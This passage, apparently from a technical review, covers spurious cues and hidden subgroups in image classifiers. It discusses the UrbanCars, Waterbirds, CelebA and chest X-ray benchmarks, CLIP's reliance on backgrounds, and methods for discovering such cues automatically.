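To observe this, researchers need a dataset with two known cues, so that they can withhold the labels for one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars for this purpose in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The two cues are the background and the object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither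 matches in 0.25%.

The table gives test accuracy, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. The average is weighted by each group's share of the training set.

| Training | Average | Only the background is unexpected | Only the object is unexpected | Both are unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
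| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Group DRO trained with only background labels gained 9.5 points on cars with an unexpected background but lost 17.3 on cars with an unexpected object. Training with only object labels had the opposite effect.

A benchmark with annotations only for the background could easily fail to show the loss. Suppose nobody had noticed the objects, so that they still matched the car 95% of the time in the test set. Accuracy on unexpected backgrounds would be 0.95 × 91.8 + 0.05 × 39.5 = 89.2%, up from 79.6% with ERM. Accuracy on expected backgrounds would fall by about two points, so the method would seem to have fixed most of the problem.

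Guessing the groups from a reference model did not avoid the trade-off, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were between 71% and 72%. *Just Train Twice* with a one-epoch reference model shrank the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on unexpected backgrounds from 15.3 points to 8.1, but widened the gap for objects from 11.2 to 13.3. With a two-epoch reference model, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3.

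*Peel, Don't Whack* explains such trade-offs with a linear model in which each feature has a salience s, the strength of its pull on the answer. Of the cues that the model still uses, let H be those that point to the right label in a given group, and M those that point to the wrong one. The model is right on that group when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in H} s_j > \sum_{j \in M} s_j$$

Suppose that the bird has a salience of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. For a waterbird on land with a helpful watermark, the margin in favor of the correct class is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If training makes the model ignore the watermark, the margin falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong, because the watermark had been offsetting the background. When the background and watermark both favor the wrong class, ignoring the watermark raises the margin from −2.5 to −1. In this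 model, removing another spurious cue never lowers worst-group accuracy over all combinations of cues, though accuracy can fall in individual groups.

The rule also implies that a developer doesn't have to remove every cue. Once the model ignores the background, the bird outweighs the watermark by 2 to 1.5, and the model classifies every group correctly.

The same pattern appeared in real photographs when a watermark was added to Waterbirds and one cue was randomized in the training images. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on birds with only an unexpected watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only an unexpected background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy over all the combinations rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and 98.2% with both randomized.

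The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since group DRO raised accuracy on images where both cues were unexpected, whichever labels it was given. A worst-group score over all eight groups therefore improves even as reliance on one cue grows, and Li and colleagues instead report a separate gap for each cue. Their method trains one final layer per kind of edited image and a classifier to weight those layers. It reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points without labels for individual images, but someone still has to list the cues before writing the edits.

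### Subgroups inside a label

Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions but not for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain, and then labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains by hand.

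| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Drains were present in 80% of the test cases, so the overall AUC mostly describes already-treated patients, not the untreated ones a screening tool has to find. The published AUCs are not quite consistent, since an 80–20 mixture of 0.94 and 0.77 is 0.91. They probably use different comparison images, but the gap between the two subgroups is much larger than this discrepancy.

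Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a label covers several kinds of case and a model fails on a kind that nobody recorded. A spurious cue is only one possible reason for the failure. One model found 98.1% of all hip fractures, but 90.0% of subtle fractures (38 cases) and 91.1% of fractures of the neck of the thigh bone (81 cases). On a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the X-rays with that disease were labelled abnormal, so part of the gap comes from the labels.

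Ordinary photographs have unrecorded subgroups too. Fatima and colleagues point out that ImageNet objects are mostly central and fill about half of the picture on average, and they tested objects pasted in a corner as well as in the center. A ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) scored 80.3% on ordinary photographs, while the usual version scored 76.1%. When the objects filled a quarter of the image and sat in a corner on another image's background, the network with stronger augmentation scored 36.4% and the usual version scored 46.6%. Choosing between the two by average accuracy would have favored the one that does worse on those images.

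### When a group itself changes

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed which examples the smallest group contained between training and test, but kept the group's definition the same. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training, such as mallards and grebes, and all seabirds in the test, such as gulls and puffins. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods that use group labels.

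| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed species | CelebA, original | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE, which starts from a small balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages, had the best score on the original CelebA and lost 34.7 points when the men wore glasses. The size of that loss is uncertain. The official test set has only 180 blond men, and if 20 of them wear glasses, the standard error is about 11 points. PDE's scores also varied by 11 points between training runs. But every method lost at least 18 points, so scores clearly fall.

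The changed Waterbirds seems easier for group DRO because the original has label errors. Jo and colleagues removed from the changed version three landbird species that the original script marks as waterbirds. When those labels were corrected in the original data as well, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original and 91.7% on the changed version. LISA and PDE probably lost more than the table shows, because their original scores come from the uncorrected data.

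The new method widens the uncertainty set. Besides the group shares, it lets each example's features z(x), the inputs to the network's last layer, move a short distance in the direction that hurts the model most:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \leq \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\Big]$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ε sets the overall size of the movement. The allowed distance is larger for small groups because a few examples are a poor guide to the rest of the group. In Waterbirds, it is 7.9 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method can be used without identifying glasses as the problem, but 72.1% is still 18 points below its score on the original data.

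### Why not annotate everything

A researcher could try to close these gaps by recording more attributes. With a yes-or-no label and k yes-or-no attributes, the number of groups is

$$2 \times 2^k = 2^{k+1}$$

Each photograph in CelebA has 40 binary annotations. If hair color is the label, combining it with the other 39 gives 2⁴⁰ groups, or about 1.1 trillion. The dataset has 202,599 photographs, roughly one for every 5.4 million groups.

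Cells become too small to use long before that. The next table assumes that the classifier's true accuracy is 80% and, optimistically, that each attribute after gender splits the 180 blond men in the test set evenly.

| Attributes | Groups | Blond men per cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gender) | 4 | 180 | 3 points |
| 2 | 8 | 90 | 4 points |
| 3 | 16 | 45 | 6 points |
| 5 | 64 | 11 | 12 points |
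| 9 | 1,024 | 0.7 | cannot be measured |

The more strongly attributes correlate with the label, the faster the groups that conflict with those correlations shrink as attributes are added. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, of which 56 are on land. If a second cue also matched the label 95% of the time, about three waterbirds would conflict with both cues. With a third such cue, usually no waterbird would conflict with all three.

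Scoring the attributes one at a time would need only 39 × 4 = 156 overlapping groups, but it would miss failures that depend on a combination of attributes. In UrbanCars, ERM was right on 28.4% of the images where both cues were unexpected. When the balanced test set was grouped by background alone, ERM's accuracy on images with unexpected backgrounds was about 55%.

### Models trained on unknown data

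CelebA labels hair color and gender, so a researcher who trains a classifier on it can count the blond men. The training data for large pretrained models are often secret, and even public collections have no labels for most attributes. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's behavior which cues are spurious.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife, with backgrounds labeled by hand. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept a class only if its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. In each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. For polar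 bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow (easy) and 70.9% on grass (hard). The final dataset has 45 classes and 13,100 photographs.

| CLIP version and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 points |

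The drop in the first row is partly due to selection, since the photographs were chosen using that model's failures. The other rows are better evidence that CLIP models share the problem. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops. This may be due more to the selection than to the models, because choosing photographs by ImageNet models' failures would probably have favored CLIP.

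An accuracy difference between backgrounds may also have causes other than the model's reliance on the background. A vulture against the sky has a clear outline, while one in a tree may be half hidden. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that, for some models, reliance on the background does not explain the whole CounterAnimal gap. To remove the background's influence, they also tried cutting out each object with a segmentation model and classifying it alone. Accuracy reached 100% on UrbanCars and nearly that on Waterbirds. However, one of their two ways of picking the right object uses the correct label, so such scores may be an upper limit on what the method can achieve without it.

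Zero-shot scores on Waterbirds depend heavily on the setup. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 70.1%, while Roder and Schweighofer measured 31.5% for CLIP. The two studies may differ because they used different model versions or worded the two class names differently. The mislabeled species lower both waterbird scores, because a model that never trained on the benchmark is unlikely to classify a meadowlark as a waterbird, but they cannot explain the 18-point gap between backgrounds.

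Sometimes people can trace a cue to the training data. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that a ResNet-50 used the watermark to recognize them. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models lost only four to five points overall, but their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a public collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons. Outsiders cannot run this check for versions trained on private data.

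### Searching for cues without names

Li and colleagues found the watermark by inspecting images, which is slow. Automated methods, often called slice discovery, search for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version. They clustered the examples within one label by a network's features, then compared the cluster that had the highest error rate with the one that had the lowest. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the two clusters had similar proportions of the subgroups that the radiologist had labeled.

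Newer searches describe candidate cues in words. The 124 cues in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* come from four sets of questions about images, 55,911 questions in all:

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 questions wrongly.
2. Asked whether a spurious cue could explain each error, it named one in 1,717 cases.
3. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these and corrected the descriptions where necessary.
4. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 points better without the cue.

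Only 11% of GPT-4o's explanations convinced the reviewers, and 7% also passed the image test. A cue with no effect could still pass that test by chance. If each model were right half the time, one model would show a 30-point difference by chance in 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about 34%. The risk is lower when a model gets nearly all or nearly none of the pictures right, so the share of false cues is hard to estimate.

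The 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources and 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with cues. Some of the cues fit the term "spurious" only loosely. For example, the visual resemblance category includes mistaking a mannequin for a person, which is an error about the object itself.

*Peel, Don't Whack* proposes cues from a model's mistakes and tests them by editing images. A vision-language model captions the examples that the classifier gets wrong or barely right, and those it gets right most confidently. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses about the context and discards any that concern the object. The method keeps a hypothesis if editing the cue changes the classifier's output more than an irrelevant edit does.

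This method named the background on Waterbirds, both cues on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. When its answers were scored by keywords fixed in advance, it found the known cue on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and on two under a strict one, which mostly rejected plurals. The test's results depended heavily on which irrelevant edit was used for comparison. When that edit was a small change to the pixels, the test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. When the edit was itself such a swap, the test confirmed no placebos and kept all the genuine cues, but the researcher made this change after seeing the placebos confirmed.

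| Search | Candidates | Held up | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | clusters in two X-ray datasets | one dataset | a radiologist's labels |
| Explaining errors (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*) | 1,717 cues | 194, then 124 | reviewers, then an image test |
| Contrasting errors with successes (*Peel, Don't Whack*) | cues for five datasets | two or four datasets | keywords for the known cue |

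If editing a feature changes a model's predictions, the model uses that feature, but the feature may not be spurious. In an experiment on Waterbirds with watermarks, one possible edit replaced the bird with one of the other type while keeping the old label. The test flagged this edit along with the background and watermark edits, since a good classifier should respond to the bird. The bird edit was rejected after an audit of 50 edited images, because the correct label had changed in all 50. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

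A search can also miss real cues. In another experiment, *Peel, Don't Whack* added eight artificial cues to cat and dog pictures, all of which agreed with the label most of the time. Changing a single cue rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it, and in three of five runs a test that counted changed answers found no cue at all. Measuring the shift in the network's output before it was converted to an answer revealed all eight. The researcher could count the misses only because the cues were planted. Nobody has a complete list of the cues in chest X-rays or CLIP's training data, so a search there can show how many of its candidates are real but not how many cues it missed.
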